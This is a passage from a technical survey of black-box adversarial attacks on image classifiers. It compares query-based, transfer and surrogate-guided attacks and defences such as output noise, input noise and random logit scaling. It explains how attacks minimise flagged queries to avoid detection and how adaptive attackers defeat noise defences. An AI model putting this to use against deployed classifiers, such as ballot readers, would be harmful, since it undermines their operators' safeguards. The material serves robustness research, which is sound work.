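Wang and colleagues compare the four queries with about ten for a full binary search, which is 2.5 times as many. In their experiments, RayS used on average only 1.3 to 2.0 times as many queries as ADBA. The one-query rejections in RayS probably explain part of the difference. The table shows their results for untargeted attacks on 1,000 pictures with a ResNet-50, an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries.

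| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt | 9.2% | 2,097 | 1,387 |
| Sign-OPT | 22.5% | 3,042 | 1,727 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 12.7% | 1,220 | 401 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 1,244 | 721 |
| ADBA | 97.9% | 769 | 339 |
| ADBA-md | 99.3% | 686 | 273 |

The 12.7% for HopSkipJumpAttack is hard to reconcile with its developers' test, in which the median largest change was 0.007 after 20,000 queries. Wang and colleagues may have run the l2 version, and they used newer network weights. The comparison between RayS and ADBA is more reliable because both search the same patterns under the same norm.

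### Why random guessing fails and flipping works

Liu and colleagues supply a theory for these attacks. They prove that sign flipping can approximate the signed gradient, the direction in which FGSM moves. They begin with an attacker who draws complete sign patterns at random and keeps the best. To have a probability of 1 − δ that at least one pattern has a cosine of ζ or more with the gradient, it is enough to draw

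ln(1/δ) · e^(Cdζ²)

patterns, where C is a constant of at least 1. For a CIFAR-10 picture, d is 3,072. With C = 1, a target cosine of 0.1 and an even chance of success, the number is

ln 2 · e^30.72 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹³

This many draws are enough, but fewer may suffice. If no small group of entries dominates the gradient, the cosine between a random pattern and the gradient has a standard deviation of about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A cosine of 0.1 is then 5.5 standard deviations from zero. About one pattern in 67 million reaches it, so about 46 million draws give an even chance of finding one. That is far fewer than 1.5 × 10¹³ but still too many to be practical, and the number also grows exponentially with d.

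An attacker who sees scores can get the same cosine of 0.1 by averaging only about 31 random directions, according to the formula for Gaussian noise. Averaging uses every answer instead of keeping only the one for the best pattern. RayS also carries each successful flip into the next pattern, so we can conclude little about it from the theorem about independent draws, even for the simple version that flips one value at a time.

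For the version that flips blocks, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the final pattern agrees with the signed gradient. The bound falls as the attack's total error in choosing blocks, summed over all rounds, grows. An attacker can't know these errors in advance, and so can't use the bound to predict how many queries a given picture will need. The bound does suggest that a better starting pattern and a more careful choice of blocks would help.

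### A better start and better blocks

RayS and ADBA start with plus signs everywhere, whatever the picture. Liu and colleagues instead build the starting pattern from the picture's frequencies. They divide the picture into small blocks, such as 8 × 8 pixels, and apply the DCT to each. For every frequency, they measure how much its weight varies from block to block, then draw Gaussian noise with the same variance. They convert the noise back into pixels and use the signs as the starting pattern, without any queries.

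This works if networks are sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary photographs. On a vision transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variation across frequencies was 0.81 for brightness and around 0.9 for the colour channels. On ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for colour but only 0.03 for brightness, to which the network is more sensitive, so the explanation is incomplete for that network. The starting pattern still worked well on ResNet-50, with a median boundary distance of 0.069, compared with 0.34 for Gaussian noise and 0.53 for RayS's start. With a limit of 0.05, many pictures need little or no further search.

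The starting pattern contains runs of neighbouring pixels with the same sign. Equal blocks, as in RayS, cut across these runs and may combine pixels that need opposite changes. Liu and colleagues never split a run, so they search over about 6,000 to 20,000 runs in an ImageNet picture instead of 150,528 values. They combine the runs into larger groups, compare pairs of groups much as ADBA does, and split the groups in later rounds. If only one candidate in a pair succeeds, they also compare it with an earlier success that ADBA would have discarded.

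They prove that if the gradient's signs also form coherent regions, this search agrees with the signed gradient at least as well on average as a search over equal blocks. That assumption doesn't fully hold in the convolutional networks they measured, where the largest 2% of gradient entries change sign at almost every pixel, so a search over larger units can't get all of them right.

The new start and the new search seem to work best together. In a test on a vision transformer with 500 queries, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of pictures with either starting pattern. The new search with the new start succeeded on 85.5%.

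The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet pictures and an l-infinity limit of 0.05. DPAttack is the method of Liu and colleagues. One version uses the DCT block size that did best on average across the tested budgets, and the other chooses a size for each picture, which takes about 15 queries.

| Query limit | HopSkipJumpAttack | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed size | DPAttack, chosen size |
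|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 37.0% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a fixed block size, DPAttack already reached 37.0% after 10 queries, so most of its early lead comes from the starting pattern. By 500 queries, it leads ADBA by only a few points, a difference that could be chance with 200 pictures. HopSkipJumpAttack's rate falls slightly between 20 and 50 queries, which suggests that Liu and colleagues ran each budget separately.

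DPAttack's advantage is smaller against networks trained to resist attacks. On one such ImageNet network, with 1,000 queries, its two versions succeeded on 50.5% and 48.5% of pictures, compared with 45.0% for ADBA and 44.5% for RayS. On a CIFAR-10 network, all four attacks had success rates between 20.0% and 22.5%.

### When one answer costs more than another

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, question whether the total number of queries is the right measure for attacks on filters that penalize flagged inputs. A query is flagged when the classifier returns the original label, which happens about half the time in ordinary decision-based attacks. In the comparison of A and B, RayS would have 9 flagged queries out of 20, and ADBA 3 out of 6. Every pattern that RayS rejects with a single query also produces a flag.

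In the uneven search of Salmani and colleagues, the size of each step depends on c, the weight given to a flagged query relative to any other. The attacker places each query a fraction 1/(c + 1) of the way along the bracket from its misclassified end, which is a tenth of the way when c = 9. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the bracket, that query has a nine-in-ten chance of going unflagged, which removes a tenth of the bracket, and a one-in-ten chance of being flagged, which removes nine-tenths.

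The average query then costs 1.8 and shrinks the bracket by about 0.47 of a halving, so each halving costs about 3.8, compared with an average of 5 for ordinary binary search. When c = 1, the two methods are the same. As c grows without limit, the uneven split becomes a line search that moves towards the original in tiny steps and stops at the first flagged query.

Salmani and colleagues say that their split minimizes the expected cost, but the same calculation gives a lower cost for a larger step. With c = 9, placing each query 17.6% of the way along lowers the cost per halving to about 3.6. With c = 1,000, the cost is about 500 for binary search, 175 for their split and 132 for a step of one part in 190. Their split therefore achieves most of the saving.

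The noisy queries used to estimate a gradient matter more, because they take up most of the budget in attacks such as HopSkipJumpAttack. Salmani and colleagues move the centre of the noise away from the boundary into the wrong-label region, so that fewer copies return the original label, and they give those rarer labels more weight. Each query then provides less information about the gradient but has a lower average cost. Suppose c = 100 and the attacker moves the centre by twice the distance that a noise step typically covers perpendicular to the boundary. Only 2.3% of the copies then return the original label. By the earlier calculation for a flat boundary, each label is worth 0.13 of a score instead of 0.64, but the average query cost falls from 50.5 to 3.3. The attacker therefore gets about three times as much information for the same total cost.

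With c = 100 and a total cost of 150,000, using both changes reduced HopSkipJumpAttack's median l2 distance from 4.66 to 2.16 on one ImageNet network and from 4.21 to 2.06 on another. The gains were generally small at c = 2 and c = 5, where ordinary attacks are already close to the best choice.

A higher cost for flags can also change which attack looks best. On one of these networks, the unmodified HopSkipJumpAttack came second of four attacks at c = 2 and a total cost of 10,000, but last at c = 1,000 and a total cost of 250,000. This is partly because the second budget allows only about 500 queries if half are flagged, and HopSkipJumpAttack does poorly with so few.

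Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some needed only moderately more queries in total, while others needed far more. According to Salmani and colleagues, the version based on HopSkipJumpAttack can make around a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If an ordinary attack achieves the same result with 10,000 queries, half of them flagged, the stealthier attack is preferable only if one flagged query is worse for the attacker than about 200 unflagged ones.

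Salmani and colleagues found that their modified attacks beat this stealthier version at cost ratios of 10,000 and 100,000, and when they counted only flagged queries. However, *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that the few hundred flagged queries that the attacks of Debenedetti and colleagues still make are plenty to alert a defender.

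## Query cost compared with transfer and white-box attacks

White-box attackers need the model's parameters and transfer attackers need a good surrogate, but both need few or no queries. Whether a few hundred or a few thousand queries is too many depends on how hard the parameters or surrogate are to get.

### What each family pays

A white-box attacker gets an exact gradient from one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the total is about the same as answering three queries. An attacker who sees only scores and probes with random noise would need about 50,000 queries on an ImageNet picture to get an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is 0.5.

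A transfer attacker computes the same kind of gradient on a surrogate, using their own hardware. Zheng and colleagues found that most transfer methods come close to their best success rate after about 50 iterations, so an attack that uses five surrogates together takes about 250 gradients per picture. Several methods that use momentum did best with 10 iterations and got worse with more, because the accumulated gradients pushed the perturbation in the wrong direction.

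Obtaining the surrogate is the larger burden. The attacker has to train or download a network that does the same task as the target, and it is hard to know in advance which network will work. Zheng and colleagues used twelve ImageNet networks from four families as surrogates for one another. Perturbations transferred fairly well within a family, but the type of network was a poor guide to transfer between families. For example, they transferred readily between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer.

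On the BlackboxBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, the same PGD attack fooled a VGG-19 network on 98.6% of pictures, a ResNet-50 on 55.7%, a PyramidNet on 12.6%, and a network trained on adversarial examples on 4.4%. VGG-19 was almost certainly the surrogate, since every method in the same part of the leaderboard fools it more than 96% of the time. If so, 98.6% is the white-box success rate, and the attack succeeded much less often when transferred to the other three networks.

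A query attacker doesn't need a surrogate model, but must make new queries for each image. Using a surrogate can reduce the number of queries. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) measured this saving in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, and the last two rows of the table show their results.

| Attack | Setting | Cost per picture | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
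| White-box FGSM (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Untargeted, shallow MNIST classifier, l-infinity limit 0.25 | One exact gradient | 99.9% |
| White-box PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | Untargeted, CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, l-infinity limit 8/255 | Repeated exact gradients | 54% |
| Transfer attack (Mądry and colleagues) | The same network and limit | Repeated surrogate gradients | 36% |
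| Best transfer combination (Zheng and colleagues) | Untargeted, average of 17 ImageNet networks, l-infinity limit 0.03 | Gradients from several surrogates | 78.5% |
| PGD transfer (Brunner and colleagues) | Targeted, ImageNet Inception-v3, l2 limit 25.89 | One surrogate, at most 15,000 queries | 9% |
| Label-only sampling with a surrogate (Brunner and colleagues) | The same network, pictures and limit | One surrogate, median of 5,432 queries | 85% |
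| Scores and random noise (Cheng, Dong and colleagues) | Untargeted, ImageNet ResNet-50, l2 limit equal to about 8 brightness levels per value | Mean of 673 queries | 99.6% |
| Scores, random noise and a surrogate (Cheng, Dong and colleagues) | The same network and limit | One surrogate, mean of 265 queries | 99.6% |

Only rows that share a setting can be compared directly. The two Mądry rows count every misclassified image, including any that the network gets wrong without an attack.

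### A transfer attack and a sampling attack on the same pictures

In 2018, Brunner and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a fixed target label. The transfer attack was PGD with gradients from the surrogate. Their own attack was the Boundary Attack with smooth noise, a mask and gradients from the same surrogate. The table gives the share of pictures on which each attack had met the distance limit.

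| Queries | PGD transfer | Combined sampling attack |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 10% |
| 2,500 | 8% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 69% |
| 15,000 | 9% | 85% |

The transfer attack was ahead at 500 queries but hardly improved after that. In most cases it never succeeded, and when it did, it succeeded almost immediately. PGD relies on the surrogate's gradient, so if the surrogate is wrong about the target, further steps repeat the error. The sampling attack can still make progress in that case because part of its sampling is random.

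The 9% result is limited evidence about transfer attacks in general, because it comes from plain PGD on one weak surrogate. Brunner and colleagues used a single ready-made network, Inception-ResNet-v2, which had no training against adversarial examples. They chose it to show that their attack could benefit from a surrogate too weak for direct transfer. The task was also targeted, which is where transfer attacks do worst. A better surrogate or a group of surrogates could have done much better.

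Brunner and colleagues' entry in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge used two public networks as surrogates, one of them adversarially trained. With 1,000 queries per picture, adding the surrogates' gradients to smooth noise reduced the median l2 distance from 15.1 to 9.5. On ImageNet, a weak surrogate alone had raised the Boundary Attack's success rate only from 33% to 38%. Most of the other winning attacks in the challenge were variants of PGD transfer that used large groups of adversarially trained surrogates. Brunner and colleagues placed ahead of most of them with weaker surrogates, so queries added something even there.

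*Guessing Smart* also tests the attack on Google's commercial image-labelling service. After 346 queries, the service labelled one photograph of a person "bear", though the perturbation was still visible. The paper presents this as a demonstration that a label-only attack can work when the attacker doesn't know the full list of labels, but a single picture doesn't give a success rate.

Such cases may not be representative of services in general. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* cites studies that report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, then tests attacks directly on cloud services. It finds the attacks less effective there than research papers claim, and attributes the difference to several common mistakes in how those papers measure efficiency.

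### Drawing the noise towards a surrogate's gradient

Brunner and colleagues set the weight of the surrogate by hand, while Cheng, Dong and colleagues calculate it in their method, P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free). P-RGF is a score-based attack that uses the one-sided estimator and changes only the directions in which the attacker adds noise.

Let v be the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1. For each query the attacker draws a random direction w, also of length 1 and at right angles to v, and uses

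u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · w

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the attacker searches only at right angles to the surrogate's gradient, and at λ = 1 they use that gradient as the estimate and make no noisy queries.

The right weight depends on α, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. If α is negative, the attacker reverses v. With n noise directions and d values in the picture, Cheng, Dong and colleagues show that the expected error is smallest at

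λ = (1 − α²)(α²(d + 2n − 2) − 1) / (2α²dn − α⁴d(d + 2n − 2) − 1)

This holds when α² is between 1/(d + 2n − 2) and (2n − 1)/(d + 2n − 2). Below that range λ is 0, and above it λ is 1.

These limits are easier to read in terms of queries. By the cosine formula for random noise, a surrogate gradient with cosine α is worth about

α²(d + 1) / (1 − α²)

random queries. On an Inception-v3 picture, with 268,203 values, a cosine of 0.1 is worth about 2,700 queries and a cosine of 0.02 about 107. The lower limit in P-RGF corresponds to a surrogate that is worth about one query, and the upper limit to one that is worth about twice as many queries as the attacker was going to make. With n = 50, the attacker skips the noisy queries as soon as α reaches 0.019. The two gradients are then still almost at right angles, at 88.9 degrees.

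The attacker doesn't know α, but can estimate it from scores with a few queries. One query a short way along v gives the slope of the target's loss in that direction, and α is this slope divided by the length of the target's gradient. The squared slope along a random direction averages 1/d of the squared length, so a few random directions are enough to estimate the length. Cheng, Dong and colleagues use ten, which gives a typical error of about 22%, and repeat the measurement only every ten steps because the length changes slowly.

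The P-RGF tests used untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, 50 directions per estimate and at most 10,000 queries. Each table cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries in successful attacks.

| Noise | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 97.7% / 1,309 | 99.8% / 749 | 99.6% / 673 |
| Surrogate, λ fixed at 0.5 | 96.5% / 1,119 | 97.8% / 710 | 98.7% / 635 |
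| Surrogate, λ fixed at 0.05 | 97.8% / 1,021 | 99.7% / 624 | 99.3% / 511 |
| Surrogate, calculated λ | 98.1% / 745 | 99.6% / 331 | 99.6% / 265 |
| Tiles, no surrogate | 99.1% / 910 | 100% / 372 | 99.7% / 429 |
| Tiles and surrogate, calculated λ | 99.1% / 649 | 99.8% / 250 | 99.6% / 232 |

The calculated weight reduced the average number of queries by 43% to 61%, while the fixed weights reduced it by 5% to 24%. Much of the difference probably comes from the attacker skipping the queries at some steps, which it never does with a fixed weight below 1.

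The theorem behind the method supports this reading. Suppose α is 0.01 on an Inception-v3 picture, so that the surrogate's gradient v is by itself about as accurate as an estimate from 27 unguided queries. The best weight on v is then only 0.013, and 50 guided queries give an estimate about as good as 57 unguided ones. Biasing the noise towards v distorts the estimate in the same way as a graded mask, which cancels most of the benefit. If the attacker instead estimated the rest of the gradient with unguided noise and then added v in proportion to the measured slope along it, the combined estimate would be about as good as one from 77 unguided queries. P-RGF is therefore not the most efficient way to combine a surrogate with queries, though it was a large improvement on using either alone.

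The saving was greatest on ResNet-50, the target most like the surrogate, but it was nearly as large on VGG-16, which is from another family. The surrogate also saved less when the noise was restricted to tiles. Tiles alone reduced the average number of queries on ResNet-50 from 673 to 429, and adding the surrogate reduced it to 232. As the attack went on, the surrogate's gradient agreed less with the target's, and the calculated weight fell. This fits the test by Brunner and colleagues, in which transfer worked early or not at all.

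All three targets were trained on the same collection of photographs as the surrogate, with the same 1,000 labels. An attacker who doesn't know the target's training data may not find as good a surrogate, and would then save fewer queries.

### Fifty-nine attacks under the same rules

The 2025 version of BlackboxBench provides a larger comparison using a common set of tests. It covers 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks in 14,950 evaluations, each of one attack on one target model under one setting. It tests the query attacks against ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ordinary ImageNet targets include ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3, a ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

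Zheng and colleagues allow 10,000 queries per picture for an untargeted attack and 100,000 for a targeted one, because most targeted attacks would not produce any adversarial examples with 10,000. They limit the perturbation to 0.03 in the l-infinity norm and 3 in the l2 norm. They test on one picture from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same when they drew new sets of pictures five times.

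CISA, which estimates a gradient from labels, performed best among label-only attacks. Its perturbations shrank fastest in the early queries, and Zheng and colleagues attribute its lead to how it adapts its noise and step size during the attack. RayS and another random-search attack also got close to the original input quickly, while Opt and Sign-OPT were still far from it after many queries. In untargeted l-infinity attacks, random-search methods as a group did better than gradient-estimation methods, which agrees with the results of Wang, Zuo and colleagues for RayS and ADBA.

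The leading score-based attack was MCG, which combines queries with information from surrogate models. Three other attacks that use surrogates, including P-RGF, also reached high success rates sooner than the attacks without them. In targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 and defended networks, score-based methods used from a few thousand to 30,000–40,000 queries, and MCG used the fewest.

Surrogates mainly make attacks faster. They can guide the search, but they can't help if no adversarial example exists within the perturbation limit. With 10,000 queries and the usual limit, almost every score-based attack eventually succeeds on most pictures in the untargeted test. At a limit of 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% and all the others on 100%. At 1/255, no attack did better than MCG's 31%, which Square Attack matched without a surrogate.

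Zheng and colleagues ranked transfer attacks by average success rate over 17 ImageNet networks. Among single methods, SIA, which transforms the image before computing gradients, ranked first for untargeted attacks. The Bayesian Attack, which modifies the surrogate, ranked first for targeted attacks. The researchers also tested 98 pairs of methods, and the best pair had a 78.5% success rate in untargeted attacks with an l-infinity limit of 0.03.

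That average slightly overstates the attack's success on unfamiliar models, because five of the 17 targets were also surrogates. Even if the attack fooled those five every time, its average on the other twelve would still be about 70%. That is a high rate for an attack that makes no queries to the target, and three of the twelve had been trained on adversarial examples. Targeted transfer remains much weaker, even though Zheng and colleagues doubled the l2 limit and allowed more iterations for targeted attacks. Methods that modify the surrogate narrowed the gap considerably.

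For transfer attacks, the benchmark's "query number budget" is the number of iterations on the surrogate, so a transfer attack with a budget of 50 makes no queries to the target.

### Whether queries improve a transfer attack

BlackboxBench shows that surrogates help query attacks. Several transfer attacks also make a few queries to the target. BASES, for example, computes perturbations against a group of surrogates and uses the target's outputs only to adjust each surrogate's weight. Because the attacker searches over only a handful of weights, the search can take very few queries.

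*TransferBench* tests how much those queries contribute to attacks that use groups of surrogate models. It covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with varied pairings of surrogates and targets, and it includes robust targets and baseline attacks that make no queries to refine the result. It finds that existing methods do not generalize to the harder settings and that refining attacks with queries brings "little to no benefit".

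This doesn't contradict Zheng and colleagues, because the two compare different things. An attack such as P-RGF can search the whole image and uses the surrogate to speed up the search. An attack that only adjusts the weights of its surrogates is limited to the perturbations they can produce together, so if none of them resembles the target, even the best weights work poorly. The finding does weaken any claim that three or four queries are enough to attack an arbitrary model, since an attack with so few queries depends almost entirely on its surrogates.

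How well the surrogates match the target matters most when the target has been trained to resist attacks. Zheng and colleagues found that perturbations rarely transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, which they attribute to the spatial frequencies each kind of network relies on. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that BASES succeeded on 1.26% of pictures against the most robust models, and on 12.55% when its surrogates were also robust. Changing the surrogates raised the success rate tenfold without better use of queries, but the attack remained weak, failing on about seven pictures in eight. Publishing a robust model also helps attackers, because it gives them another surrogate.

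### Ballot images in 2026

Nearly all of these results come from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven black-box attacks on classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The images are 40 × 50 greyscale scans (2,000 values each), with only two labels. Researchers have proposed such classifiers for American elections, but the classifiers are not yet a full part of the process.

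Square Attack, which uses the classifier's output scores, was the strongest attack overall, with the lowest remaining accuracy on five of the eight classifiers. ADBA was the strongest label-only attack. On a small ResNet, with an l-infinity limit of 16/255, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 0.4%, ADBA to 27.0% and RayS to 41.6%. The comparison isn't quite even, because Square Attack was allowed 60,000 queries per image and the label-only attacks 10,000.

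Many of the other results are at or very near 50%. The test used 250 blank and 250 filled bubbles for each classifier. An accuracy of exactly 50% therefore probably means the attack changed every picture of one kind and none of the other, which an average over both kinds doesn't show.

Most transfer attacks did badly. The best, an l-infinity attack, reduced the small ResNet's accuracy to 50% but failed on every picture against a transformer, whose accuracy ADBA reduced to 49.4%. The transfer attacks in this test also used queries, because Acharya and colleagues trained the surrogate, a VGG-11, on 2,000 pictures that the target had labelled, along with further pictures generated during training. The 2,000 labels average four queries for each of the 500 pictures attacked, and would average 0.04 over 50,000 pictures. A query attack's average doesn't fall this way, since most of what the attacker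 learns about one picture is of no use for the next.

The ranking of the attacks changed when Acharya and colleagues printed the altered pictures and scanned them again. On six of the eight classifiers, the strongest attack was a transfer attack that limited the total change (the l1 norm), which left accuracies between 52.2% and 82.0%. ADBA no longer fooled any of these six. The surrogate for the printed test was trained on scanned pictures, which may have helped, but this can't fully explain the result because the l-infinity transfer attack used the same kind of surrogate and left at least 99% accuracy on all six. The kind of perturbation evidently affects whether it survives printing, which query counts don't measure.

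### When Square Attack beats a white-box attack

On ordinary networks, exact gradients work much better than estimated ones. Zheng and colleagues compared PGD and NES on the same ImageNet images and found that PGD can succeed in relatively few iterations where NES fails or needs many more queries. However, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues report that Square Attack had a higher success rate than gradient-based white-box attacks on some standard benchmarks.

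A white-box attacker has all the information Square Attack uses and could run it too. If Square Attack outperforms a white-box attack in a comparison, that white-box attack was not the best one available.

The usual cause is gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before the network receives it. A very small change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is 0 almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. With an l-infinity limit of 0.1, Square Attack moves a whole square of pixels from one end of the permitted range to the other. This change of 0.2 is enough to reach the next rounding level, so the score changes and the attack can continue. A stronger white-box attack would ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did against such defences.

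A loss surface with many small bumps has a similar effect. The gradient describes the slope at only one point, so PGD can stop at the top of a bump that a large square perturbation steps over.

A difference in computation can produce the same result even on a model with good gradients. PGD with 100 steps takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes, or about as much computation as 300 queries. A Square Attack run of 10,000 queries takes about 33 times as much. A fair comparison would give PGD the same computation, so the attacker could run it from 33 random starting points, or with different step sizes and losses, and keep the best result.

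If Square Attack lowers a model's accuracy more than a white-box attack does, it is useful to repeat the white-box test with more restarts, another loss and gradients that bypass any rounding or randomness. If the stronger white-box attack then lowers accuracy further than Square Attack did, the first test was too weak. Otherwise, the accuracy under Square Attack is still the better estimate of the model's robustness, because a robustness test can only give an upper limit on accuracy under the best attack. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring robustness, includes Square Attack alongside gradient-based methods, where it can expose a defence that has only made its gradients hard to follow.

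## From 2019: Defences that disturb or watch the queries

Query attacks depend on small differences between the model's answers to nearly identical pictures. NES compares the scores of pictures that differ by noise of size 0.001, and HopSkipJumpAttack collects the labels of many noisy copies of one boundary picture. A defender can alter the answers to obscure these differences, or store the queries and detect how similar they are. Both approaches can protect a model already in use without retraining it.

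### Signal, noise and repeated queries

Suppose one noise step changes the loss by s, and the defender adds fresh random noise with standard deviation τ to every answer. The attacker subtracts one noisy answer from another, so the error in the difference has a standard deviation of √2 · τ. Querying each picture k times and averaging divides this error by √k. The error is as large as the signal when

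k = 2(τ/s)²

With s = 0.001 and τ = 0.01, this takes 200 queries per picture, and the attacker still mistakes a rise for a fall, or the reverse, 16% of the time. Reducing that to 2.3% takes 800 queries per picture. Doubling the noise or halving the step quadruples the number of queries.

This calculation suits Square Attack, which decides after every comparison whether to keep a change. An attack that averages many random directions can tolerate errors in single comparisons. If the loss is linear and n is far below d, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient becomes about

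√( n / (d(1 + ρ)) ), where ρ = 2(τ/s)²

and s is now the typical change in the loss. The defence multiplies the number of directions needed by 1 + ρ, which is 201 in the example. If the attacker repeats each comparison k times and tries fewer directions, the factor is k + ρ. Repeating a query is therefore never better than trying a new direction. It also follows that a defender gains little against these attacks by always giving the same answer to the same picture.

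Larger steps help the attacker more than repeating queries does. A step ten times as long reduces ρ by a factor of 100 without extra queries, as long as the loss stays roughly linear over that distance.

### Output noise and input noise

Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, add Gaussian noise to the probabilities that the model returns. An ordinary user gets a wrong label only if the noise changes which label comes first. With τ = 0.01, two labels whose scores differ by 0.05 swap places about 0.02% of the time, and two that differ by 0.01 swap 24% of the time. (The paper's own formula for this risk divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, so it gives different values.)

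Noise with a τ of 0.001 stopped ZOO, and the models' accuracy was unchanged even at 0.01. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the success rate of the NES attack fell from 100% to 73% at τ = 0.01 and to 2% at τ = 0.1. The larger noise would probably affect ordinary users. With 1,000 labels and τ = 0.1, the largest noise value is typically about 0.32, so a correct label with a score of 0.5 would lose first place about 5% of the time if the other scores were near zero.

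Khan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence, averages up to 100 answers and runs ZOO for twice as many iterations. This did not restore ZOO's success, but they do not report trying a larger step. ZOO changes a pixel value by only 0.0001, so a step of 0.01 would reduce the effect of the noise as much as averaging 10,000 answers. ZOO's loss also uses logarithms, which magnify noise in small probabilities and leave an error even after averaging. The attacker can reduce this error by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

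Qin and colleagues criticize earlier work on small noise for ignoring the attacker's option of using larger noise. Their Random Noise Defense adds Gaussian noise of size ν to the picture before the model classifies it. A steep loss then magnifies the defender's noise and the attacker's step equally, so the slope cancels out. In the linear model, the number of directions grows by a factor of

1 + 2(ν/σ)²

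where σ is the size of the attacker's noise. They derive an upper bound on the number of queries that grows with (ν/σ + 0.71)², which has the same leading term once divided by its value at ν = 0.

With ν = σ = 0.01, the factor is only 3, and the NES attack almost never failed on CIFAR-10 within 10,000 queries. With ν = 0.02 and σ = 0.001, the factor is 801, and NES failed on 76.2% of ImageNet pictures. Averaging ten answers within the same total budget barely changed NES's failure rate, to 78.1%, which is consistent with the formula. It reduced Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1%. On CIFAR-10, averaging lowered NES's failure rate slightly, from 48.4% to 44.3%.

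The defence looks weaker when the attacker tunes both the step size and the number of repetitions. Against a ResNet-50 with ν = 0.02, NES then failed on 24.5% of ImageNet pictures and Square Attack on 10.1%. The noise also lowered the network's ordinary accuracy from 74.9% to 73.0%, and that of a CIFAR-10 network from 96.6% to 93.6%.

Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on noisy pictures so that it would tolerate more noise. On CIFAR-10, this let them raise ν to 0.05 with an accuracy of 92.4%, and the failure rate of NES rose from 5.0% to 51.6%. On ImageNet, the failure rate of Square Attack rose only from 10.1% to 14.6%, and accuracy fell to 71.15%.

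### Random Logit Scaling

Noise strong enough to hide the score differences can also change labels. *Random Logit Scaling* (July 2026) avoids this by multiplying all the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities, by one random positive factor. The factor changes with every query, but the order of the labels stays the same, so the defence doesn't reduce accuracy.

If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of two labels, scaling changes their ratio to

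(p₁/p₂)^m

Suppose a model gives two labels scores of 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4. With m = 0.5 the ratio becomes 2, and the user sees 0.67 and 0.33. With m = 2 it becomes 16, and the user sees 0.94 and 0.06. An attacker who compares two such answers may see a large change in the score even though the picture hasn't changed. The paper draws m uniformly from 0.5 to 10 or from 0.5 to 1,000. In the wider range, most answers are so close to 1 and 0 that the scores contain little more than the label.

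With the wider range, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate on an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 100% to 48.5%, under an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. SignHunter fell from 100% to 21.4%, the bandit attack from 99.6% to 27.5% and NES from 99.3% to 56.9%. The defence also reduced the success of ZO-signSGD, a relative of NES, and of BruSLeAttack, which changes only a few pixels. However, it made confidence scores less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.5%.

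Successful runs of Square Attack on the defended ResNet-50 averaged only 14 queries. Apparently, the model misclassifies most pictures either almost immediately or never. The search probably stalls because an answer with a small m looks like a big improvement, and better pictures found later cannot get below its misleadingly low score.

The attack succeeds more often when it averages several answers per comparison. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, averaging ten answers raised its success rate from 36.3% to 42.5%, and averaging 25 to 100 raised it to between 70% and 76%. The larger averages were tested on a different sample of pictures, which may explain part of the increase. Still, the result suggests that an attacker can use extra queries better by averaging than by running the ordinary attack for longer. This undermines one of the paper's arguments, that the defence provides genuine robustness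 because doubling the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised the ordinary attack's success rate by only about two points.

The paper tests its defence against only one adaptive attack, averaging. The defence multiplies every logit by the same factor, so the factor cancels out of the ratio between any two logit differences. A stronger test would include an attack whose objective uses these ratios, at least where the returned numbers are precise enough to recover them.

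### Gradient Confusion

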